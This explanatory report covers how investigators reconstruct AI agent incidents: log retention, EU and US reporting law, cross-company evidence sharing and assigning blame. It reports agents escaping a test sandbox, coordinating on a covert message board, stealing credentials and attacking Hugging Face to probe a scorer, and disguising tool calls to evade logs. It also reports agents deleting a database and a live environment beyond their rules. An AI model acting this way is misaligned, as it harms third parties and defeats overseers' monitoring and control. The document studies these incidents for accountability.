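Article 12 specifies what logs must contain only for remote biometric identification systems. Those logs must record at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. For other high-risk systems, the article does not mention prompts, reasoning or tool calls. An integrator could plausibly argue that a list of actions is enough, though the article's stated purposes for logging give a regulator some grounds to disagree. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has published a guide to these records that covers who keeps them and what they contain.

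An agent doing maintenance work for a car-rental software company would probably not count as high-risk, so the Act would not require logs of an incident like the one at PocketOS even after 2027. When a system is high-risk, the duties can still leave out half of the companies involved, because neither a company that only supplies the model nor a cloud host is the provider of the system under Article 19.

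Article 25(4) of the Act offers a partial remedy by requiring a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers, including the model provider. The agreement must specify the information and technical access that the system's provider needs to comply with the Act. The 2026 amendments made breaches of this rule punishable by fines. The companies could use the agreement to settle how long each keeps its logs and which trace identifier they share, but Article 25(4) does not require this.

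### How long model providers keep text

For most agents, then, how long the text is kept depends on contracts. Ezell and colleagues report that, as of May 2025, Anthropic stored business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, for up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage policies, and otherwise as the law required. They also report that Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers *zero data retention*, under which the provider does not store the text unless the law requires it. These terms can change, so an investigator should use the contract in force on the day of the incident.

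If the 30-day term still applied in April 2026, Anthropic would have deleted its copy of the PocketOS conversation around 24 May unless someone intervened. Crane's post made the incident public a day after it happened, so there was ample time to preserve the copy. If Cursor had a zero-retention agreement that covered his account, Anthropic may never have stored one. Neither company has said whether a copy was deleted, preserved or never stored.

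Crane may not have been able to find out either. Cursor presumably held the contract with Anthropic, and Crane was Cursor's customer. A deployer can ask its integrator what terms apply to the model, but it usually has no say in them.

The longer exception for policy violations is of little help with accidents because it is meant for misuse. An agent that deletes the wrong volume during routine work may not trigger it.

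### A harm found on day 45

Retention periods matter most when nobody notices the harm right away. In a hypothetical example, an agent reorganises a shop's files on day 0 and makes a folder of invoices public. On day 45, a customer finds one of the invoices through a search engine. The model provider deleted the text it had stored on day 30, but the integrator keeps its logs for 90 days, and the deployer and the cloud host still have theirs.

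| Causal question | Can investigators answer it on day 45? |
| --- | --- |
| Which command made the folder public, and when? | Yes, from the integrator's tool calls and the host's request log |
| Did the token permit more than the task needed? | Yes, from the host's record of the token and the deployer's record of the task |
| Did anyone approve the command? | Yes, from the integrator's and deployer's approval records |
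| Did the model have a rule against sharing in its input at that step? | Only if the integrator logged full inputs, including anything it shortened or dropped |
| Did the model's reasoning mention the risk? | Only as far as the provider returned the reasoning and the integrator stored it |
| Which model version answered? | Yes, if the integrator logged the responding model |
| Did the provider's safety filter flag the request? | Probably not, if the provider deleted the filter's decision with the text |
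| Would another model have done the same? | A replay could estimate this, if the full inputs survive |

What investigators can learn about the model's behaviour depends almost entirely on which fields the integrator chose to record. If it recorded only those that OpenTelemetry requires or recommends, investigators could establish what the agent did but very little about why. Their findings would then tend to stop at "the agent opened the folder" or "the deployer gave it too much access", because those are the parts they have evidence for.

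Even if the integrator kept full logs, it would be the only company with a copy of what the model received and wrote. The provider could not check whether that copy was complete, and the integrator would benefit from showing that the model was at fault. A provider could help address this by keeping a hash of each request and reply after deleting the text. The hash would show whether the integrator's copy matched the original without revealing the conversation.

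The integrator keeps its logs for another 45 days, so someone has to request them before day 90. If the customer had found the invoice on day 91, the host's log would still show the command, but no record of the model's input or output would remain unless the deployer had saved the session. For a high-risk system under the AI Act, the integrator would normally have to keep the logs for six months. The model provider's deletion on day 30 would probably still be lawful.

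An outsider could plausibly discover an incident late. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of incidents in generative AI cloud services in which people reported 38.3% of the incidents before automated monitors had caught them. They also expect that companies cannot detect some diffuse harms and must rely on the people affected. The 38.3% figure does not measure how long those reports took, so it cannot show whether 30 or 90 days is usually enough.

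### Privacy, secrecy and cost

Keeping complete logs of every agent also does harm. An agent's inputs can contain customers' names, private messages, source code and passwords, often about people who never chose to use the agent. The PocketOS trace probably contains the token that deleted the volume, and anyone who read the log could have used the token until somebody revoked it. Keeping logs longer gives thieves and curious employees more to find. Pseudonyms offer limited protection because researchers have shown ways to identify people in supposedly anonymous data, as Sidhu and colleagues note.

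Some of this material has little value as evidence. Logging software can replace a token with its hash, and an investigator can still match the hash against the tool supplier's records. Ezell and colleagues would have companies put redacted logs in ordinary incident reports and keep complete logs for investigators who request them.

Companies have reasons to keep fewer records. System prompts and scaffolding can be trade secrets, and a detailed log can become evidence against the company that made it. Ezell and colleagues accept that unclear liability rules may discourage firms from documenting incidents. But a missing log can also hurt a company. If Cursor's scaffolding did ask for approval and somebody clicked yes, the approval log would be Cursor's best defence. The harder problem is that a company has to decide what to record before it knows whether the record will help it.

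Storing the full input at every step makes the record grow faster than the conversation, because the scaffolding resends the whole text each time. Suppose an agent takes 200 steps and each adds 1,000 tokens (units of text, each roughly a short word). Storing every full input would take 1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 200), or 20.1 million tokens. Storing only the new text at each step would take 200,000 tokens, about a hundredth as much. The smaller record is reliable only if the integrator also records every deletion and summary. Otherwise, the reconstructed input will contain text that the model did not receive at that step.

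To resolve the conflict, Ezell and colleagues mainly propose keeping logs for a default period and extending it where incidents are more likely or more serious. Their examples include agents that help with financial decisions, have access to purchasing accounts, or view information about weapons. This is a sensible compromise, but it could easily miss an accident like the one at PocketOS, which arose from routine work in a test environment that nobody would have classified as risky beforehand.

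A rule based on what the agent does would work better in such cases. The scaffolding could keep the full trace for longer whenever a session includes a deletion, a payment, a change of permissions or the use of a credential that the deployer had not assigned. Traces from most harmless sessions would still expire on schedule. However, the software could fail to recognise a destructive command, because the command can be an ordinary web request.

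Ezell and colleagues acknowledge that a full investigation may be impossible under a zero-retention contract, and suggest that strict eligibility rules for these contracts could at least reduce misuse. Such rules would do little about accidents, which trustworthy customers also have. But a zero-retention contract limits only what the provider stores. A hospital or law firm that wants no text on a model provider's servers could still store the agent's traces itself, if the integrator's product lets it export them.

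Once somebody suspects an incident, the deployer can ask each company to place a *hold* on one session's records, which suspends their routine deletion. Holding one conversation takes few resources and exposes far less private data than keeping everybody's for longer. But the request has to identify the session and reach every company before the shortest retention period ends. A deployer that knows only its own name and the approximate time may get a slow answer. The EU's AI Office can order companies to retain data, but mainly where the same company developed both the model and the system, which would leave out a Cursor agent running a Claude model.

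The deployer can also destroy evidence by reacting too quickly. An agent's current input may exist only in the memory of a running program, and AI Investigations warns that stopping the agent can erase it. For the first hours of an incident, it recommends revoking the agent's credentials, then disconnecting it, then suspending it, and shutting it down only as a last step. Revoking the credentials comes first because it prevents further damage while leaving the session intact.

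## Access to evidence across companies

Even when a company has kept its records, an investigator still has to get access to them. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Each company held about half of the evidence, and both later published what they found.

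OpenAI had trained the models, built the test software and set the tasks, so it was the model provider, the integrator and the deployer. Hugging Face was in the position of a tool supplier because the agents acted on its service, but it had never agreed to take part. The evidence was therefore split between the agents' operator and the service they acted on, much as PocketOS and Cursor held part of the evidence about the deleted database and Railway held another part.

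### What each company could see

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company recovered a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions. The company's later forensic analysis counted about 17,600 over two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Staff used the log to work out the order of events, identify the credentials involved and separate real damage from decoys. They could also tell that the attacker was an automated agent system, probably built on software for security research.

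Most of the activity came from a research model that only OpenAI had, and the rest came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was running with reduced safeguards. Hugging Face couldn't tell which model was behind the activity or who was running it. It incorrectly suggested either a commercial model that somebody had tricked into ignoring its safeguards or an openly available model that had none.

| Question | Hugging Face's records | OpenAI's records |
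| --- | --- | --- |
| What did the agents do inside Hugging Face? | A detailed log of their actions | The agents' commands and the results that came back |
| Which models were they, and who ran them? | No answer | Both models, and the test they were running in |
| What was their task? | No answer | A set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym |
| Why did they attack Hugging Face? | No direct evidence | The agents' written reasoning and their messages to one another |
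| Had anything similar happened before? | No known warning | Observations and alerts going back to May |

Hugging Face also had trouble analysing its own evidence. Its staff first tried commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. They switched to GLM-5.2, an openly available model, on their own machines, and finished in hours what they said would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials in the log from reaching another company. Investigators of other agent incidents may well need a model they can run themselves.

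### How the two halves came together

On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face only as a customer, to ask whether its data was affected. Two days later, a security alert about unusual activity inside OpenAI's research systems led OpenAI staff to the agents. At first the staff saw no connection with Hugging Face.

According to OpenAI's technical report, its staff found the connection to Hugging Face on 20 July, when they discovered Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside company. They passed the credentials on to Hugging Face, which replied that it had already replaced two of them during its own response. Hugging Face had also found the same storage account and the name of one of OpenAI's servers. OpenAI publicly acknowledged its role the next day.

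Hugging Face's investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server, but it is unclear when its staff noticed the name or whether they could have known it was OpenAI's. The two companies had no shared trace identifier, so they matched their records using stolen credentials, an account and a server name. This might have taken much longer if the agents had not also set off an alarm inside OpenAI.

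OpenAI's first public description of the models was imprecise. On 21 July, it described "an even more capable pre-release model" working alongside GPT-5.6 Sol, as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*. In its August report, OpenAI called this model an internal research prototype that it had never intended to release.

### The warning signs from May

OpenAI had evidence of similar behaviour two months before the intrusion. On 12 May, an agent in a training run left a note for other agents in an internal store of software packages. Other agents found such notes and began to reply, turning the store into a message board that OpenAI had not intended.

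| Date | What OpenAI's staff saw | What they did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late May | An internal team observed an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | No published response |
| 27 June | Responders to a security alert traced the activity to ExploitGym and the message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 5 July | Responders to an outage found that somebody had taken administrator control of the package store | They took the store offline, fixed known weaknesses and told its maker about one of them |
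| 7 July | No new sign reported | OpenAI resumed its hacking tests |

According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for the July response didn't know about the message board or understand its significance, although the responders on 27 June had already identified it. The information seems to have been lost within a single company, either between teams or between responders and leaders. An investigator therefore can't assume that what one team at Cursor or Anthropic knows has reached the people who could act on it.

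OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes part of the failure to weaknesses in how staff escalated early warnings. The company is writing clearer rules on when to raise a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a test or approve its restart. For the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. These remedies are plausible, but OpenAI has not explained why the observation in May was not escalated further, and it was still reviewing its process in August.

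OpenAI also had software that monitors models' written reasoning, but was not running it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI had improved its monitoring with knowledge of this incident.

The causes may extend to senior management. According to a New York Times article summarised in AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604*, two employees had warned top executives about security months earlier, and the executives ignored them. The technical report concentrates on systems and models, so an investigator who relied on it alone would have little to put in the management row of an AcciMap.

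### What outside reviewers could examine

OpenAI brought in three outside organisations. It says one of them, the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike, helped validate its key findings and recommend improvements. OpenAI retained CrowdStrike, among other experts, to assist its outside lawyers. Companies often arrange forensic work this way because it can give them grounds to keep the results out of later lawsuits, although OpenAI has not given that as its reason. The public knows about CrowdStrike's role mainly from OpenAI's account.

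METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published their own findings. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes three researchers spending six days at OpenAI over three visits. They accepted no payment but used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models.

| The reviewers had | The reviewers did not have |
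| --- | --- |
| About 1.2 million entries from the main message board | Direct access to OpenAI's systems to collect data themselves |
| About 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full written reasoning | The ability to run the research model that led the attack |
| Conversations with nine OpenAI researchers | A remit to examine safeguards, training or OpenAI's own investigation |
| Permission to describe the scope and terms of their work | Control over which other non-public details they could publish |

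METR and Redwood's main contribution was to explain the agents' motive. The reviewers found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because the agents wrongly believed it would check how they had obtained each answer. Early reports said that the agents wanted to steal the answers to their exercises, but the reviewers found that the agents had worked out within hours how to produce them. Hiding the answers better would have been an obvious remedy for theft, but it would have done little about agents that already had them. About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

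This finding depended on how much data OpenAI shared. For the first two visits, the reviewers had about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third, OpenAI supplied nearly 1,200 that it had selected with a much simpler search for use of the message board. The reviewers then revised their report substantially. To test how complete the new set was, they picked 100 messages at random and checked whether it included the agents that had sent them. They concluded that the set included the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity.

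OpenAI and the reviewers appear to disagree about whether the agents tampered with the evidence. METR estimated that about 7% of the transcripts contained tool calls that an agent had successfully disguised as something else, though all the cases it found were small tests. OpenAI said that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately receive. Both statements could be true if OpenAI's monitors use a different log from the transcripts it gave the reviewers. Neither account settles this, because the reviewers did not see OpenAI's report before publication and checking its claims was outside their remit.

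The reviewers acknowledged that they had too much text to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents that made mistakes, some of which the reviewers did not catch for some time. They also acknowledged that they did not want to discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced judgement calls in drafting the report and negotiating redactions. They stand by their conclusions, but a reviewer who needs the company's goodwill for the next investigation is in a weaker position than one who can demand evidence.

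### What remained undisclosed

OpenAI limited the reviewers' public report to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while their private report had over a hundred. It also removed some figures to protect its intellectual property. The reviewers wrote that no other information important to their conclusions was missing, except where they noted it.

The limits on the reviewers' questions probably mattered more than the redactions. Their remit excluded the training incidents in May, the agents' takeover of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, and the origins of the behaviour. OpenAI's finding that its training had rewarded agents for probing systems outside their task therefore rests on its own analysis. OpenAI did ask the reviewers to add a question about whether the design of ExploitGym, which other people had built, contributed to the behaviour.

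Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's report omits the specific prompt its researchers gave the agents. OpenAI also identifies one affected service only as "Organization 1".

*Blumenthal Demands Answers from Sam Altman*, published by Senator Richard Blumenthal's office, reproduces a September 2026 letter in which the senator complained that OpenAI had allowed the reviewers only one week of data. This is nearly right, because although the agreed period ran from 26 June to 13 July, virtually all the transcripts were from 7 July or later.

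### Findings after the August reports

More evidence emerged after both reports came out on 26 August. Blumenthal's letter cites researchers who found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website, apparently from OpenAI's agents, which had used the site to communicate for weeks. The researchers believe OpenAI knew about this by June and took steps to cut off access. On 25 September, researchers at Parse published a technical reconstruction of the attack on Hugging Face. According to the AI Incident Database, the agents had created nearly a million shortened links for the attack, and OpenAI called Parse's findings consistent with activity it was already investigating.

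OpenAI has also widened its own review, which had already identified compromised credentials on four platforms besides Hugging Face. OpenAI first treated the intrusion mainly as a security problem but came to see it as one result of models using unacceptable strategies on hard tasks, according to its running page of updates, *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*. The company still considers the intrusion the most severe such activity it has found. The AI Incident Database lists a related case from September in which OpenAI's agents reportedly posted ChatGPT users' images to outside websites in 53 instances.

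A single final report would have missed much of this. Investigators of agent incidents should probably publish early findings with a date and a clear scope, as METR and Redwood did, and expect to revise them.

### Why companies withhold evidence

The most obvious reason is legal exposure. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in the week of the August reports, and that other states' attorneys general had asked the company to preserve documents. Blumenthal wrote that breaking into other firms "could be considered a federal crime". A frank internal message about the 27 June decision to let the test continue could help both an investigator and a prosecutor.

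Trade secrets are a second reason, as OpenAI's redactions show. A transcript can reveal how a company trains its models. Descriptions of unfixed security flaws can also help attackers, so some delay is reasonable.

User privacy is a stronger reason to withhold evidence in some incidents than in others. The Hugging Face agents were working on test exercises, so OpenAI could share their transcripts without exposing its customers' conversations. An investigator of the 53 image postings would have to handle private pictures. An investigator who requested every Cursor session that used a Railway token would receive the source code of companies unconnected to PocketOS.

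Contracts can also stop a willing company from helping. An integrator may have promised its model provider that it would keep technical details confidential, and promised its customers that it would keep their data private. A deployer that has no contract with the model provider, which was probably PocketOS's position, has no contractual right to the provider's help.

### Ways to obtain it

Contracts can require companies to preserve and share evidence, as well as restrict access to it. A deployer's agreement with its integrator could require the integrator to freeze a session's records on request, pass the request to the model provider within a day, and let both companies share the records with an investigator. The integrator would need matching terms in its contract with the provider. A car-rental software firm has little power to negotiate such terms with Cursor, but large customers and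 insurers might have enough, and Cursor could then offer the same terms to all its customers.

No contract of this kind would have helped Hugging Face, which didn't know whose agents were attacking it and so couldn't have asked the operator to preserve its records. A shared channel might have filled this gap. Hugging Face could have sent the large model providers a hash of each stolen credential, and they could have searched their agents' logs for a match without learning the credential itself. OpenAI's agents had posted such credentials on their message board, so a search on 16 July might well have found the connection four days sooner. Such a search would miss agents run privately on openly available models, and providers would need strict limits on searching their customers' conversations.

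A hold can also conflict with repairs. OpenAI wiped the agents' message board when it rebuilt its package store in July, but staff had first saved a copy of the old storage.

Access to the model is harder to arrange. After the incident, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model. This was sensible, but it meant METR and Redwood couldn't run the model to replay what happened. OpenAI kept copies in restricted storage, so investigators could in principle still run it in a sealed environment on OpenAI's premises. They would submit recorded situations and observe the responses without receiving a copy of the model.

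METR proposes that investigators be able to do this with every model involved in a serious incident. According to The Decoder, METR also wants them to have complete transcripts, interviews with staff, and automated searches of training data for similar behaviour. For the most thorough investigations, it suggests retraining models without parts of the data to see what changes. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months. The proposal is not binding, and neither is the advice of Ezell and colleagues on keeping records.

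### Who must report an incident

European and American laws create some duties, but none covers all four roles. The table shows who must follow each set of rules as of December 2026.

| Rules | Model provider | Integrator | Deployer | Tool supplier | Start date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | No, unless it also provides the system | Yes, for high-risk systems | Must inform the provider and the authorities under Article 26 | No | August 2026 on paper, but the rules for high-risk systems start in December 2027 or August 2028 |
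| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Yes, if it signed and its model is among the most capable | No | No | No | Binding reporting duty behind it since August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Yes, for frontier models | No | No | No | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, above $500 million in annual revenue | No | No | No | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Yes, large frontier developers | No | No | No | Start of 2027, with audits from 2028 |

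A company that fills two roles has the duties of both. For instance, if Cursor trained its own frontier model, the state laws could apply to it as a developer.

Article 73 contains the clearest duty to investigate. The provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident, such as a death, serious harm to property or a major disruption of critical infrastructure. The normal limit is 15 days, with 10 for a death and 2 for critical infrastructure. The provider must also investigate the incident. Until it has informed the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later search for causes. This rule protects only the evidence that the provider controls.

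The code of practice applies to models rather than systems. Providers of the most capable models can follow it voluntarily to meet their binding duty under Article 55 of the Act to track and report serious incidents. Signatories have 2 to 15 days to report, depending on the harm, with 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach. They are also supposed to analyse the causes. The reporting period starts when the provider learns that its model was involved. In the Hugging Face case, that would have been about 20 July, a week after the attack ended. Hugging Face's own disclosure would not have started the period.

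California gives frontier developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Most categories of incident in the definition require death, injury or a catastrophe, but one covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control or monitoring. The deception must show a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happen outside a test meant to provoke such behavior. Whether the Hugging Face attack qualifies is debatable. The agents tried to deceive the scorer, and ExploitGym tested hacking rather than deception, but a lawyer could dispute whether the risk was high enough.

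New York allows only 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), which describes the Illinois law as similar. The Illinois law goes further by requiring annual independent audits of large frontier developers, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) identifies it as the first state law to do so. An auditor might notice that warnings do not reach the people who can stop a test, even if no incident has occurred. But an audit of OpenAI would not give anyone access to Hugging Face's logs.

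None of these rules would clearly have required a report on PocketOS. The agent was probably not high-risk, nobody died, and the loss was far from catastrophic. None of the rules in the table covers Railway, although it had the best evidence of the deletion.

### The NTSB's party system

Aviation has a long-established way to collect evidence from companies that may be at fault. When the NTSB investigates a crash, it can give *party* status to organisations whose staff, products or operations were involved, such as the airline and the manufacturers of the aircraft and engines. Each party sends technical specialists to join working groups, led by NTSB investigators, on subjects such as engines or flight operations.

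The party system of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) gives the board engineers from the companies involved, who know the equipment better than its own staff do. In return, the companies learn quickly of any danger in their products. Companies can't send lawyers or insurers as their representatives, and they may not release information about the investigation without the board's approval. In 2018, the NTSB removed Tesla as a party to its investigation of a fatal crash in California after the company published details about it.

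The parties help establish the facts, but the NTSB alone does the analysis and decides the probable cause. Parties can submit proposed findings, which the NTSB can reject. The NTSB can also subpoena evidence from companies that refuse to cooperate.

In a PocketOS investigation, engineers from Anthropic, Cursor, PocketOS and Railway could have combined their logs into one timeline under an independent leader, but they would not have written the conclusion. Railway's engineer could have explained what the token permitted, and Cursor's could have pointed out any approval prompt missing from the timeline.

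OpenAI supplied METR and Redwood with expertise and data, as a party to an NTSB investigation would. The most important difference is that OpenAI also set the period, agreed the questions, and could remove non-public information from the report. An NTSB investigator who discovered the warning signs from May could have pursued them without being limited to a set period or agreed questions.

The party system also has flaws. RAND's *Safety in the Skies*, a study of the board from around 2000, warned that parties facing lawsuits have a conflict of interest and may steer an investigation. Victims' families have no seat in the working groups. The legal protection is also incomplete, because courts exclude the board's conclusions from damages cases but can admit its investigators' factual reports. AI companies would therefore still have some reason to be guarded about what they share.

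### Should there be a standing AI investigator?

The United States has tried a version of this for cybersecurity. The Department of Homeland Security set up the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2022, with members from government and industry. Its 2024 report examined how hackers had read government email on Microsoft's service. The State Department had discovered the intrusion using detailed logs that many other customers lacked because Microsoft charged extra for them. The board concluded that Microsoft's errors were avoidable and its security culture was inadequate.

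The US Cyber Safety Review Board had no power to compel evidence and depended on voluntary cooperation. Some of its members worked for companies that competed with those under review. In January 2025, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed all the members while they were examining a Chinese intrusion into American telephone companies.

Congress is now considering a replacement, which DiMolfetta (2026) reported on 18 November in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*. An older bill from Senators Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would make developers submit information to the Department of Energy before they deploy advanced systems. Blumenthal cited it in his letter as the kind of mandatory oversight the incident calls for, but it is mainly a programme for evaluating risk rather than investigating accidents.

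In the meantime, senators have tried to investigate the incident. According to IAPP, Hawley planned a Senate subcommittee inquiry and sent OpenAI 16 questions with a deadline of 1 October. METR's president, Chris Painter, gave the Senate written testimony on 30 September about the incident and wider patterns in agent risks. Committees can publicly demand answers but rarely have enough staff to read a thousand transcripts.

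The argument for a permanent body is strongest where voluntary access failed. Fortune (2026) called for a regulator that could make AI companies hand over evidence, and cited Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who compared the restricted review to a plane crash investigation limited by the manufacturer. A permanent body could also connect incidents across companies. METR documented 44 cases of agents acting against their users' intentions at major developers by May 2026, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed intrusions by their own models soon after OpenAI did.

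Opponents of compulsion can reply that it might make companies less candid. OpenAI gave METR and Redwood unredacted transcripts within weeks, and its researchers answered questions freely, which they might not have done under subpoena. Few people have the skills to investigate such incidents, and many of them work for the companies concerned. An agency that held transcripts, security flaws and access to dangerous models would also attract thieves. And agents cause far more small accidents than aeroplanes do, so the agency would have to decline to investigate most of them.

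Most of these objections concern how to design the body. The NTSB shows that an agency with the power to compel evidence can still obtain most of it through cooperation. Congress could also protect the body's findings from use in lawsuits, as it does for the NTSB, and let investigators examine evidence on a company's premises instead of collecting copies. The Cyber Safety Review Board's fate suggests that the body also needs a legal basis that one department can't undo and members without a stake in the companies under review.

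The objection about numbers is harder to answer, because an agency would need a threshold, and an incident like PocketOS, with a few days of lost bookings and no injuries, would probably fall below it. Deployers of that size would still depend on their contracts for evidence, whatever Congress decides about the largest incidents.

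## Responsibility, liability and blame

An investigator who can't get evidence from every company may have to rely on one company's explanation. Companies often blame "user error", and headline writers often blame a "rogue" agent. Either explanation can be partly true, but an investigator who accepts it may stop before asking what made the harm possible.

### "User error" at Amazon

In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, let the company's coding agent, Kiro, change a live system. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", which interrupted a service for 13 hours. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, the newspaper also reported that AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers using them. The changes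 did not need the usual approval from a second person.

Amazon replied the next day that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, its spending tracker for customers, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer had asked about it. The fault was a misconfigured role, or set of permissions, and Amazon argued that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same result.

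Amazon does not deny in its statement that Kiro deleted the environment, so the two accounts differ more in how they describe the event than in what happened. Kiro could not have made the deletion with a narrower role, and the wide permissions would have done no harm that day if it had chosen a smaller change. Amazon is right that access was a cause, but this doesn't rule out the agent's choice as another.

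"User error" also does not specify which user made the error. Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", so somebody else may have set up the role. Amazon built Kiro, employed the engineer and ran the service, so it was the tool supplier, the integrator and the deployer. Whoever misconfigured the role probably worked for Amazon. Amazon also said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but it has not disclosed whether the engineer had switched this off or approved the deletion.

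Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* quotes Amazon's claim that the involvement of AI tools was a "coincidence". An investigator could test this by comparing how often Kiro and engineers working by hand make such deletions with the same permissions, but Amazon has published no such comparison. Engadget also reports that Amazon's leadership set a goal of 80% weekly use for Kiro and closely tracked its adoption. That goal would belong in the management row of an AcciMap as a possible factor, although nothing published links it to this engineer's decision.

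After the outage, Amazon made peer review mandatory for production access and gave staff more training. The Decoder argues that adding these measures only afterwards fits poorly with the user-error explanation. The criticism is fair because peer review changes how the organisation works, not just how one person behaves. But the measures don't prove negligence, and American courts generally don't accept later safety measures as evidence of it, partly so that companies aren't afraid to take them. A safety investigator can still use the measures to identify something the company was able to change.

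Amazon's replies about a second incident are harder to reconcile. Employees told the Financial Times about another outage involving the tool Amazon Q Developer. Amazon said that this incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service", which suggests that something did happen. But its public statement called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". Both replies could be true if the event affected an internal system that Amazon does not count as part of AWS.

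### The moral crumple zone

When an automated system fails, the blame can fall on the nearest human operator, even if that person had little control over the system. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

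One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve had stuck open, but a control-room light led the operators to believe it had closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Early explanations still focused on operator error. Prosecutors charged Uber's test operator in Tempe but not Uber, which raises the same concern.

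Amazon's engineer may have had more control than the operators at Three Mile Island, because the engineer could choose whether to use Kiro and perhaps how much to supervise it. Whether it was unfair to blame the incident on "user error" depends on what the engineer knew about the role's permissions and what Kiro displayed before the deletion.

Approval prompts can create a moral crumple zone even when a company adds them for safety. Suppose an agent asks a developer for permission a hundred times a day and the developer approves every request. If one of those commands deletes a database, the log will accurately show that a human approved it. But the developer had little control over that command if they had no practical way to tell it from the other ninety-nine.

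### The "rogue" agent

When a company calls its agent rogue, blame can also shift to the software, which nobody can fine or question under oath. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, criticised this language at a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes his promise to keep resisting "this anthropomorphizing of these tools". According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan), he argued that when a tool does what someone told it to do, nobody asks, "what do we do about the tool?"

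According to Brinsa, Ferguson also claimed that when AI companies had described a system as slipping out of human control, the audit trails later showed that it had done what it was told. This does not fit the best-documented incidents. Nobody told PocketOS's agent to delete anything. OpenAI told its agents to complete hacking exercises, but no published evidence shows anyone telling them to attack Hugging Face. An investigator who took Ferguson's claim literally could waste time looking for an instruction that never existed.

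His conclusion is better supported than his factual claim, because people give an agent its power to act even when they don't choose what it does. Brinsa points out that PocketOS's agent broke its written rules but stayed within the access that Crane's token gave it. OpenAI likewise found that its own training had rewarded the Hugging Face agents for probing systems outside their task.

Rejecting the "rogue" explanation does not by itself make a company liable. Ferguson's remarks described how he wants to use the FTC's existing powers and created no new rule. His record also suggests he sees limits to provider liability. In 2024 he dissented when the FTC penalised Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake reviews, because he did not think the possibility of misuse by others was enough to make a provider liable.

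Criminal law is an even poorer fit. Zweifel-Keegan reports that Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, testified to the Senate that American hacking laws are not well suited to what agents do. Under the main federal statute, a prosecutor must prove that a person accessed a computer *intentionally*. That would be hard if nobody at OpenAI meant to enter Hugging Face's systems, however careless the company had been.

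### Would a competent peer have done the same?

Safety specialists use the *substitution test* to check whether blaming someone is reasonable. Neil Johnston, who worked on human factors in aviation, proposed it in the 1990s, and the psychologist James Reason built it into a decision tree for judging unsafe acts. The investigator imagines someone else with similar training and experience in the same situation, with the same information. If the substitute would probably have done the same, punishing the person achieves little and the situation needs to change.

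The test is part of *just culture*, under which staff can report honest mistakes without punishment but remain accountable for reckless or malicious acts. An investigator using Reason's tree therefore also checks whether the person meant to cause harm, and whether they knowingly broke a rule that was clear and workable. Even if a substitute would have acted differently, the investigator checks for poor training or selection before calling the person negligent.

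With a model, investigators can run the substitution as an experiment. For PocketOS, they would replay the incident with other models of similar ability. If most of them delete the volume about as often as Claude Opus 4.6 does, replacing the model would do little good. If they rarely delete it, Anthropic would need to explain why its model does so more often. Similar rates would not fully clear Anthropic, because AI companies train their models in similar ways and all of the models might be too ready to use a token they find.

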